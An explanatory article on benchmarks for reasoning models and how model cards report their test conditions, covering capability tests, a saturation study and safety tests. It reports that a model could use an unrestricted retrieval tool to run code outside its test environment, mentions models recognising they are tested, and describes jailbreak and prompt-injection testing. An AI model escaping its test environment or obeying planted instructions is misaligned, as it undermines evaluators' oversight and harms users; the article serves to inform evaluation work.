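# Benchmarks for the performance and safety of reasoning models, and how model cards should report them

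## What is a model card, and what belongs in its testing-data section?

A model card is a document published with an AI model that describes what the model is for, how the developer tested it and how well it performed. Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto proposed the form in 2018, largely with classifiers in mind, which are programs that sort photographs or comments into a few categories. Developers now also write model cards for reasoning models, language models trained to produce a long chain of intermediate steps before the final answer. Much of a modern card consists of scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. In the testing-data section, the developer describes the data, conditions and metrics used to obtain those scores.

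### What one score leaves out

In November 2026 the American developer Anthropic released the reasoning model Claude Fable 5.2. Its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists a score of 74.2% "with tools" on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions from dozens of subjects, meant to be difficult even for specialists. Two notes under the table give some of the test conditions. Anthropic ran the model at its highest reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long a model reasons before answering, and left its safeguards on.

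A reader still cannot tell which tools the model had, whether it could look up the answers online, how many times it tried each question, who judged the answers, or what happened to questions that the safeguards blocked. The same row lists 65.6% for the previous model, Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic had published 65.0% for that model on the same exam two months earlier, and the page gives no reason for the difference.

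Anthropic refers readers to the system card, its name for a long model card, for details of its methods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how many testing decisions can go into one score. The model scored 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with web search, page retrieval and code execution. Anthropic capped each run at one million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and averaged five trials. It blocked websites known to discuss the exam, had a second model check every transcript for answers taken from such sites, and marked the confirmed cases wrong. It also restricted the retrieval tool because it had found that a model could use an unrestricted version to run its own code outside the test environment. A third model, Claude Opus 4.6, graded the answers. Anyone comparing the result with another developer's would need to know whether that developer had tested its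 model in the same way.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text of a model's intermediate steps, which developers often hide from users or show only in summary. On a mathematics problem, it might contain a first attempt, a check that finds a mistake, and a second attempt. The same card reports that, while training Fable 5.1, Anthropic tracked episodes in which the model settled on an answer and then changed it ten or more times.

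An item is one question or task in a benchmark. It can be as small as an exam question or as large as rewriting the physics program Quantum Espresso in another programming language, which is one item in the software benchmark FrontierSWE v2. A split is a named part of a benchmark. OfficeQA, a set of questions about historical US Treasury documents, has a harder split of 133 questions called OfficeQA Pro. Fable 5.1 scored 80.2% on the whole set and 69.0% on the split. The metric is the rule that turns graded answers into a number. On OSWorld 2.0, where the model operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% with partial credit for each task and 41.7% when only fully completed tasks counted.

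The harness is the software that sends items to the model, collects its answers and scores them. Databricks, which created OfficeQA, gave the documents to Claude Fable 5 as images and measured 57.9% on OfficeQA Pro. Anthropic supplied the documents as extracted text and measured 67.1% for Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. An automated grader is a program or a second language model that scores answers in place of a person. For coding tasks, the grader is often a set of hidden tests. For DRACO, a benchmark of written research reports, it has to be a language model. Anthropic used one of its own because the original, a Google model, was no longer available. It cited the benchmark's creators, who had found that the choice of grader can shift scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the ranking of systems.

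### The 2018 proposal

Before model cards, developers compared models mainly by metrics on a whole test set, as *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) recounts. Such averages can hide a model's failures on particular groups of people. For example, commercial face-analysis systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, and these errors were discovered only after companies had deployed the systems.

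Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they posted as a preprint in October 2018 and published at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019. They described the cards as "short (one to two page) records" and gave them nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

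The evaluation-data section has three fields: the developer names the test data under *datasets*, explains why it chose them under *motivation*, and describes how it prepared them under *preprocessing*, such as by cropping images or dropping photographs without faces. Mitchell and colleagues wanted the test data to include sets that outsiders could obtain, and to cover difficult cases as well as typical ones. For a model meant for a workplace with demographically similar staff, they suggested one test set that matches the staff and another with people likely to give the model trouble, such as children and the elderly.

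The metrics section also has three fields:

- *Performance measures* are the metrics reported, with the reason for preferring them to others. The choice depends on who bears the errors. In surveillance, the operator may care most about people the system misses, while the people being watched may care most about false matches.
- *Decision thresholds* apply to models that produce a score, often between 0 and 1. The threshold is the point above which the developer counts the score as a "yes". A lower threshold catches more true cases and raises more false alarms.
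- *Variation* covers the uncertainty of the figures: a standard deviation or confidence interval, and how the developer calculated it, for instance from the average of five runs.

Most distinctively, Mitchell and colleagues asked developers to break down results by groups of people, by the instruments that captured the input (such as a type of camera) and by the environment, such as poor lighting. Developers should explain on the card why they had not tested a factor they knew mattered. They should also report results for combinations of factors. The paper illustrates this with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges saw that the company employed many women and many Black people, and concluded that it could not have discriminated against Black women. But the women were white secretaries and the Black employees were male factory workers.

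The specimen card for a smile detector has short entries. The evaluation-data entry names the test split of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, and gives the motivation as a basic proof of concept. The metrics entry lists four error rates at a threshold of 0.5, with 95% confidence intervals. Despite the short entries, the breakdown by age and gender showed that the detector's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. A second specimen card, for a toxic-comment detector, compares two versions of one model. The first performed poorly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later version's performance was more even.

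Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card is only as accurate as its makers are honest. They thought it unlikely that anyone could soon standardise the format tightly enough to prevent misleading results, so they also recommended outside audits and adversarial testing.

### The headings Testing Data, Factors, Metrics and Results

The term "testing data" comes from the *Annotated Model Card Template* by Hugging Face, a company whose website, the Hub, lets developers share models. A model card on the Hub is a text file with some structured metadata, stored with the model. Margaret Mitchell, the first author of the original proposal, co-wrote the 2022 guidebook that contains the template. The template keeps the core of the 2018 form under four headings.

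| 2018 proposal | Hugging Face heading | What the writer is told to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation data: datasets, motivation, preprocessing | Testing Data | A description of the data, or a link to its dataset card |
| Factors: relevant factors, evaluation factors | Factors | The foreseeable characteristics that will influence the model's behaviour, ideally with results broken down by them |
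| Metrics: performance measures, decision thresholds, variation | Metrics | The metrics used for the evaluation |
| Quantitative analyses: single and combined factors | Results | Results based on those factors and metrics, with a short summary for general readers |

The template is easier to fill in than the original and requires less information. The instructions for Testing Data do not mention why the developer chose the data or how it prepared them, and those for Metrics do not mention thresholds or uncertainty. Hugging Face makes the developer responsible for the results, but ideally the developer defines the data, factors and metrics together with a project organiser and a "sociotechnic", someone skilled at analysing how technology and society interact, such as a lawyer or an ethicist. The company also acknowledges that writers most commonly use the section "to report aggregate evaluation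 performance on different task benchmarks", a habit the 2018 proposal was meant to change.

### Model cards, system cards and model reports

The companies that build the most capable models have adapted the model card in different ways, and Google has stayed closest to the original form. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the index page for its cards, describes them as "simple, structured overviews" of how the company designed and evaluated a model. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, the card for a mid-2026 model, the evaluation section consists of a paragraph headed "Approach" and a table headed "Results", with a link to a separate page for the methodology.

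OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, a name that suits a document covering both a model and its safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, share identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and differ only in their safeguards, so Anthropic covers both in one card and notes in each section which one it tested. The scope is far wider than in 2018. The card reports evaluations in seven areas: catastrophic risks under the company's own policy, cyber capabilities, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends), the model's possible welfare, and capabilities. The capabilities chapter, which contains most of the familiar benchmark scores, starts around page 166 of more than 200.

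System cards also change after publication. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a web document dated 3 September. Six days later, OpenAI revised it to clarify, among other things, which alignment tests the company had constructed after training the model. OpenAI also published a short companion, *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*.

A model report is a different document, in which the developer describes a model's systemic risks, and the measures taken against them, to the regulator under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic's separate risk reports serve a related purpose. In them, Anthropic argues for an overall judgement of risk, whereas its system cards present test results for a particular release. In everyday use the terms overlap. For example, the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, on the forum LessWrong, calls Anthropic's system card a "200+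 page model card". "Model card" is an adequate general term for all of these documents.

### Fields the original form lacks

A smile detector takes a photograph and returns a score. With the same model, test set and threshold, another person can repeat the test and expect nearly the same result. The 2018 model card fields suit that case well, and some of them also apply to reasoning models. For example, a developer can still explain why it chose a dataset and report a confidence interval for a score.

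A reasoning model can do more or less work on the same question. The independent evaluator Artificial Analysis counted 275 million output tokens when it ran Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort through its set of tests, against a median of 72.8 million for comparable models (*Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*). It included the effort setting in the model's label, as if each setting were a separate product. The 2018 form has no line for effort, and developers can get it wrong even when they report it. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 two days after publishing it, changing the effort level listed for the model's best result on one benchmark from "max" to "high".

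Answers also vary between attempts, so a score depends on how many answers the tester samples and how it combines them. In its 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google specified that its scores were pass@1, meaning the chance that a single sampled answer is right, with no majority vote among several answers. It also gave the exact identifier of the model version it tested.

Tools and safeguards can also affect test results. A model with web search draws on material outside the test set, and that material changes from day to day. In some products, a different model may write the answer. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, describes how Anthropic's safeguards refused certain science questions or passed them to an older model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI measured 93.18% for Claude Fable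 5 when the older model answered the refused questions and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.

The number of tests also makes a single entry for "preprocessing" inadequate. The capabilities chapter for Fable 5.1 covers more than thirty benchmarks, and their conditions differ. Anthropic left out 34 of the 200 tasks in one of them, ProgramBench, because the reference programs themselves did not pass the tests reliably. It also had experts correct 31 of the problem statements in CritPt, a set of 71 physics problems. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) compared earlier documentation formats and found none that combined a reporting form with a description of each benchmark and a log of each run's prompts, outputs, scores and settings.

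For a reasoning model, the fields missing from the original form are these:

- the safeguards active during each test
- the reasoning effort and any limit on tokens
- the tools and the scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control loop that let a model act as an agent (developers often call this a harness too)
- the harness and its version
- the number of answers sampled per item and the rule for combining them
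- the grader and, if it is a language model, its version and instructions
- the version and split of each benchmark, with any items removed or corrected
- any check for contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data
- the treatment of refusals, time-outs and answers from a substitute model
- the party that ran the test
- benchmarks that the developer ran but did not report
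- tests of the reasoning trace as well as the final answer
- any sign that the model recognised it was being tested

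## Which benchmarks measure what a reasoning model can do?

Most performance benchmarks in today's model cards fall into a few families. The older families consist of questions with one correct answer each, so a program can check thousands of answers in minutes. In the newer ones, the model works as an agent, using files and software to produce a finished result that a person may need hours to judge.

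| Test | Source of the items | Items | Answer and scoring | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Mathematical Association of America, for US school students | 30 a year | Whole number from 0 to 999; exact match | Qualified students typically solve about a third |
| HMMT (February contest) | Students at Harvard and MIT | 30 in the usual test set | Number or expression; exact match | Strong school students sit the same contest |
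| FrontierMath v2 | Expert mathematicians, for Epoch AI | 338 | Short program that returns the answer; automatic check | Hours to days of a specialist's time per problem |
| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level scientists, for researchers at New York University | 198 | One of four options | On the full set, specialists 65%, skilled outsiders 34% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Nearly 1,000 specialists, for the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | 2,500 | Mostly short answers; automated grader | None |
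| MMLU-Pro | Existing exams and new questions, for a team led from the University of Waterloo | About 12,000 | One of up to ten options | None |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming-contest websites | More than 1,000 | Program; hidden tests | None in the main score |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real bug reports from open-source projects | 500 | Code change; the project's own tests | Estimated repair times |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Outside contributors, for Stanford University and the Laude Institute | 89 | Final state of a computer; automatic tests | None in the main score |
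| ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize Foundation | A set of games with several levels each | Levels completed and moves used | People new to the games |
| GDPval | Professionals in 44 occupations, for OpenAI | 1,320 | Documents, slides and other files; experts compare them blind | The professional's own version |
| Remote Labor Index | Past freelance projects, for the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | 240 | Finished project files; human judges | The freelancer's own version |
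| METR time horizon | METR, a non-profit evaluator, and other researchers | About 230 | Mostly automatic checks | Time that skilled people need |

### Questions with one correct answer

The first problem of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a typical closed-answer item. The task is to find the sum of all whole-number bases b above 9 in which the number written "17" divides the number written "97". These numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 equals 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56. That leaves b = 21 and b = 49, so the answer is 70. A grading program checks only the final answer, so a model gets no credit if it reasons well but adds the bases incorrectly, and full credit if it reaches 70 by a lucky shortcut.

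School mathematics competitions have become too easy for leading models. The USA Mathematical Olympiad, for which students qualify through the AIME, requires full proofs. Claude Mythos 5 scored 99.8% on the 2026 Olympiad, compared with 69.3% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.7, according to the wiki jc-aiwiki's summary of Anthropic's June 2026 card. The AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) remain useful mainly because their organisers write new problems every year, which models released earlier cannot have seen in training.

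FrontierMath was meant to stay difficult for longer than AIME. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, from the research institute Epoch AI, describes a base set of 295 problems (Tiers 1–3) and an expansion of 43 exceptionally difficult ones (Tier 4). Epoch AI keeps all but twelve problems across both sets private. The model may run Python code and can use up to one million tokens on each problem. It then submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number or a symbolic expression, and earns one point or none. As with AIME, nobody grades the argument, so a high score does not show that the model can write a proof.

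FrontierMath has only a rough human baseline. In a 2025 contest, Epoch AI gave eight teams of mathematicians and strong students four and a half hours to work on 23 of the problems, and the average team solved 19%. Few participants were working in their own specialty, and the problems can take a specialist days.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to part of it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the first version of Tier 4, along with their solutions. But this access does not seem to explain the early results. GPT-5 Pro solved eight different problems over two runs, and five of them were among the 20 that OpenAI could not see.

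GPQA Diamond covers biology, physics and chemistry. Scientists wrote the questions to be "Google-proof". Skilled people from other fields spent more than half an hour on each question with full web access and got only 34% right, against 65% for specialists in the field and 25% for random guessing. Diamond is the subset of questions on which the specialists who checked the answer agreed with the question's writer and most outsiders got it wrong. The same jc-aiwiki summary lists 94.1% for Anthropic's mid-2026 model, with the label "saturated". The model is therefore well above the specialists at answering hard, self-contained questions. The test does not cover choosing a research question, designing an experiment or noticing that a sample has spoiled.

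Humanity's Last Exam selected for difficulty in another way, by discarding questions that the leading models of 2024 could already answer, which is partly why early scores were low. Human performance on the whole exam was not measured, and no single person could know all the subjects. The exam still separates the leading models when they can use tools. Anthropic lists 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, 67.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra. A score with web search measures research skill as well as knowledge, so scores with and without tools can move separately. In the figures that R&D World (2026) collected from developers' cards, Claude Mythos 5 beat its predecessor without tools, 59.0% to 56.8%, but scored slightly lower with them, 64.5% to 64.7%.

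MMLU-Pro is the broadest of these tests and the easiest to run. It is a harder successor to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects from law to virology. Each question has ten options instead of four, so guessing scores 10% on average rather than 25%, and more of the questions require calculation. Leading models scored close to 90% by the end of 2025. The test is still useful for small models, but it can no longer be used to rank the strongest ones.

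### Programming

LiveCodeBench consists of puzzles from programming contests, each with its publication date, so a tester can score a model only on puzzles newer than the model. The model writes a short program, and hidden tests check its output. Like AIME, the benchmark poses clear problems with small solutions, and the model doesn't have to understand any existing code.

For SWE-bench, researchers at Princeton University collected real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the whole code base, and must fix the bug. The harness then runs the project's tests. Tests that failed because of the bug must now pass, and tests that passed before must still pass. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks checked by human engineers, who estimated that about nine in ten of the repairs would take an experienced programmer less than an hour. Even a perfect score would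 therefore mostly cover short, well-specified repairs, and it wouldn't show whether the new code is readable or easy to maintain.

By June 2026, Mythos 5 had reached 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, according to R&D World. OpenAI had already stopped using the test because of faulty items and contamination. Scores still differed widely on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set from Scale AI, where Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%.

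Terminal-Bench gives the model a command line and a task, such as configuring a server or recovering a damaged file. Automatic tests then check the machine's state, so any method that produces the right state counts. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on version 2.1. In a newer offshoot, Terminal-Bench-Science, the model has to plan a scientific investigation, carry it out in a terminal and check its own work, according to the software company Vellum. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 24.7% on it, and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% in November.

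### Abstract puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI in 2019 to test whether a program could pick up a new skill from very few examples. In the original version, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every cell of the answer must be correct. The puzzles require almost no knowledge, and ordinary people can solve most of them.

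ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. The player has to discover both the goal and the rules, and the score takes into account how many moves it needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation first measured 1.52% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then 30.16% for Claude Opus 5, as gmagazine reports. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9% for that model and described the benchmark as saturated. The result shows that a model can learn unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do. It doesn't show how well that ability carries over to an unfamiliar workplace, which the tests of paid work address more directly.

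### Paid and long-running work

In one project in the Remote Labor Index, a client has a photograph and a table of specifications for an engagement ring with a rectangular, emerald-cut stone, and wants the same ring with a pointed, marquise-cut stone. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the agent must deliver a new 3D model and photorealistic images of the ring in rose and yellow gold. Human judges compare the agent's work with a professional's files for the same brief. The main metric, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the judges find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

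This is a much stricter standard than a test of separate skills, because an agent that builds a good 3D model but delivers a corrupted image file fails the project. The projects took freelancers almost 29 hours on average. But the benchmark excludes jobs that involve talking with the client, working in a team or waiting for results, so an automation rate of 41.3% does not mean that an agent could do 41.3% of freelance work.

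GDPval contains shorter tasks from office professions, such as writing a legal brief or making an engineering drawing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and completed them themselves. Other experts compare a model's work with the professional's without knowing which is which, and the score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. The best model scored 47.6% when OpenAI introduced the benchmark in September 2025. GPT-5.5 later reached 84.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 80.3%, according to BestHub's *GPT-5.5 Launches Overnight, Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Key Programming Benchmarks*.

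A variant by Artificial Analysis, GDPval-AA, rates models against one another on the Elo scale used in chess. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) lists 1932 for Fable 5 and 1890 for Opus 4.8. On the standard scale, a gap of 42 points means the judge would prefer Fable 5's work about 56% of the time. The rating ranks models well but no longer measures how they compare with a professional.

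METR's time horizon turns the human comparison into the unit of measurement. METR records or estimates how long skilled people need for each task, mostly in software, and then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete a task, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the chance is one half. A horizon of two hours means the model succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. It does not mean that the model works for two hours or that it is reliable on tasks of that length.

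METR's time horizon has no maximum score, but METR can run out of tasks long enough to measure it. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was so wide because the model had solved nearly every task in the set.

### How quickly benchmarks age

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. FrontierMath became saturated in less than two years. When it appeared in November 2024, every model scored below 2%, according to Digital Applied (2026). Epoch AI added Tier 4 in July 2025, and Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a prediction-market page opened the same day, records a best score of 6.25%, or three of the 48 private problems. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13%. Claude Fable 5 scored about 88% in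 June 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 98% in September. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* shows that GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100% on the private problems in Epoch AI's own run on 29 September.

Some of this rise came from corrections to the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 others, after finding errors in 42% of the set. The corrections raised all models' scores and left the ranking much the same, as Digital Applied notes, so they cannot account for the full climb from 6% to 100%. Developers now also cite results that don't come from benchmarks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, mentions two open problems in black-hole physics that the models solved before release.

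The Remote Labor Index is at an earlier stage. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic's November 2026 table lists 17.9% for Fable 5.1, then two months old, and 41.3% for Fable 5.2. More than half of the gain since October 2025 came with Fable 5.2, so a model card that quoted the index in September was out of date by November.

Developers respond by changing the tests they report. Anthropic's model card for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, had sections on AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench and ARC-AGI. The company's launch table for Fable 5.2 a year later includes none of these four, though Humanity's Last Exam appears in both. A launch table is shorter than a card, but it shows which results the developer still considers informative.

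### A study of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation systematically in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 model cards and technical reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks with clear scoring and usable leaderboards, most of which had appeared in at least five reports, and added others to cover gaps such as multilingual tests. A team of 23 researchers then recorded the properties of the final 60.

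The saturation index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the uncertainty of that gap. For a score s on n items, the researchers estimate the standard error as

SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n_eff ), with n_eff = √n

They combine the errors of the two models into SE_Δ and calculate

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_Δ and S = exp(−R²)

An index S near 1 means the top five models are indistinguishable, and an S near 0 means their scores clearly differ. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the study lists 99.2% for the best model and 98.2% for the fifth. The gap is one percentage point and its standard error is about 3.4 points, so R is about 0.30 and S about 0.92. The researchers call an S of 0.9 or more very high saturation.

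By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. Age and size were the most consistent predictors, with older benchmarks tending to be more saturated and larger ones less. Several popular remedies, including hidden test questions, open-ended answers and varied wording, made no clear difference. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to saturate more slowly than crowdsourced ones, although the crowdsourced ones were also older.

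The ranking of benchmarks in this study depends less on the choice of formula than the headline count does. The study uses √n in place of n, which makes the errors larger. Akhtar and colleagues justify this as a way to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating. With the ordinary formula, MATH-500 would have an index of about 0.14, which counts as low. When the researchers applied the ordinary formula to the whole collection, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them remained in the same category. The index also doesn't account for how high the scores are. Five models stuck at 30% would look as saturated as five at 99%, although the researchers call the first case stagnation and expect that better models could end it.

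The evidence for two of the findings is weak. Only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions, too few to conclude that keeping questions private does not help. The share of saturated benchmarks rose only from 42.9% among those under two years old to 54.5% among those over five, a trend that was not statistically significant on its own. The data also contain at least one error. The study lists GPQA Diamond with 564 items, but the Diamond subset has 198, and the formula uses the number of items.

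Saturation can be good news, because models that reach the ceiling of a valid test have mastered the task. The developer can report that and move on. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers publish confidence intervals, refresh their questions and decide in advance when to retire a test.

### Which tests still separate the leaders

School mathematics, GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench Verified, FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 no longer do. The tests that still separate leading models mostly involve long agent tasks, with Humanity's Last Exam as the main exception. These are some of the scores in Anthropic's table of November 2026:

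| Test | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | 49.1% | 45.5% | 42.8% | 41.1% |
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 69.9% | 62.3% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 74.6% | 58.7% | 68.1% | 64.8% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% | 42.5% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 74.2% | 67.7% | 57.2% | not listed |
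| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | 21.3% | 20.8% | not listed |

The ranking of the four models changes from row to row. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is last on both programming tests and first on business workflows. The ranking can also change within one test, depending on the scoring method. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% when the grader uses a checklist, but trails it by 1785 to 1800 in Elo rating.

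Vellum gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points for each model on Terminal-Bench-Science, so the 6.5-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra could be due to chance. The 16-point gap between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 very probably is not. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test in the same table, the companies' scores come from different tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the companies.

The lead can also be brief. Eight days after Anthropic published its table, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and reported a new high on Terminal-Bench-Science, 9 points above GPT-6 Astra's score. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that the model also beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. Fable 5.2's score on that test excludes nine tasks that a substitute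 model answered.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) still ranked Fable 5.2 first on the company's combined index, on the physics test CritPt v2, and on HLE-Diamond, which tests reasoning and knowledge. On Artificial Analysis' new robotics test, the two GPT-6.2 models scored 79 and 78, and Fable 5.2 scored 75. That test was still a research preview, and the company was already adding harder tasks.

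## Which benchmarks measure whether a reasoning model is safe?

On a performance benchmark, a higher score means a better model. Safety benchmarks have no common direction. A high score is good on XSTest and bad on HarmBench. On the Virology Capabilities Test, it means that the model can troubleshoot experiments with viruses, an ability that would help a vaccine laboratory and a bioterrorist alike. Developers report all of these as safety results, but the tests address four separate questions:

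- Does the model refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones?
- Does it keep refusing when someone tries to get around its safeguards, or plants instructions in the material it reads?
- Could it help a person cause grave harm?
- Is it honest, and does it respect limits when it works as an agent?

| Question | Test | Items | Metric | A high score means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, plain or under attack | HarmBench | 510 harmful behaviours | Attack success rate | More harmful requests succeed |
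| Refusal, plain or under attack | StrongREJECT | 313 harmful questions | Usefulness of the answer, from 0 to 1 | More harmful help |
| Refusal | XSTest | 250 harmless prompts, 200 harmful lookalikes | Share handled correctly | Better judgement |
| Refusal | OR-Bench | About 80,000 harmless prompts, 600 harmful ones | Refusal rate | Over-refusal on the first group, caution on the second |
| Refusal | AILuminate | 24,000 prompts | Rate of unsafe answers, converted to one of five grades | Fewer unsafe answers |
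| Grave harm | WMDP | 3,668 multiple-choice questions | Share correct | More hazardous knowledge |
| Grave harm | Virology Capabilities Test | 322 questions | Share correct | More practical skill with viruses |
| Grave harm | ProtocolQA | 108 questions | Share correct | More skill at repairing lab procedures |
| Grave harm | DualChem | 600 questions | Share correct | More skill in dual-use chemistry |
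| Honesty | SimpleQA | 4,326 questions | Shares correct, wrong and not attempted | More facts right |
| Honesty | MASK | 1,500 scenarios | Share of answers that are lies | Less honesty |
| Conduct as an agent | AgentHarm | 110 tasks, 440 with variations | Credit for harmful steps completed | More harmful work done |

### Refusing the right requests

For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) used the policies of four AI companies to write 510 requests that most people would not want a public model to fulfil. Of these, 200 are plain requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a background passage and 110 with an image. The researchers reserved 410 for testing and left 100 for developing attacks and defences. They tried to exclude requests with a common innocent use, such as writing encryption functions, which is routine work for security engineers as well as a step in making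 ransomware.

They also wanted a good part of the set to be requests that a search engine couldn't answer. One of the researchers searched Google for 20 of the requests with background passages and found none of the answers, compared with about half for two older datasets.

The metric is the attack success rate (ASR):

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(xᵢ′, y)

Here N is the number of attempts to obtain a behaviour y, xᵢ′ is the model's reply to attempt i, and c is 1 if the grader labels the reply as exhibiting the behaviour and 0 otherwise. Testers can send the requests unchanged or in adversarial form, and the two rates can differ greatly, so a HarmBench score is hard to interpret unless the model card states which form was used.

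A model that refused everything would get a perfect HarmBench score. XSTest measures over-refusal, which is when a model refuses harmless requests. It has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program), and 200 harmful prompts that closely resemble them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*, a catalogue page with results for 81 models, lists the benchmark as saturated.

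OR-Bench is a much larger test of the same failure. It contains about 80,000 harmless prompts, which a language model produced by rewriting harmful ones while keeping the sensitive subject. The 1,000 that models most often refused form a hard split, and the benchmark also includes 600 harmful prompts to expose models that answer everything. Because the set is so large, language models also did the screening, so some of the prompts labelled harmless are open to dispute.

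AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 categories of hazard with 24,000 prompts, half of them private. MLCommons converts the rate of unsafe answers into a grade from "Poor" to "Excellent". "Good" means roughly as many unsafe answers as a set of reference models, and "Excellent" means fewer than one unsafe answer in a thousand. Buyers can understand the grade at a glance. However, refusals count as safe answers, so the grade needs an over-refusal score beside it.

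Developers have never agreed on a common set of safety benchmarks. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used on leading models by March 2024. In response, *HELM Safety* runs five benchmarks, including HarmBench and XSTest, on 24 models under the same conditions.

The best systems have since become so good at handling overtly harmful requests that these requests no longer distinguish between them. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped WildGuardTest from one of its indices because the benchmark, a set of labelled prompts and replies for testing content moderation, was highly saturated.

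### Refusals under attack

In an adversarial test, people or programs rework a harmful request until the model complies or they run out of attempts. A successful attempt is called a jailbreak. In a prompt injection test, the user asks for something harmless, such as a summary of a web page in which a third party has planted instructions. The agent fails if it follows those instructions. An ordinary refusal test cannot detect this failure, because the user has not asked for anything the model should refuse.

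The security company Gray Swan runs each new model through private adversarial benchmarks. It reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so lower is better. These are figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* for three models released in November 2026:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
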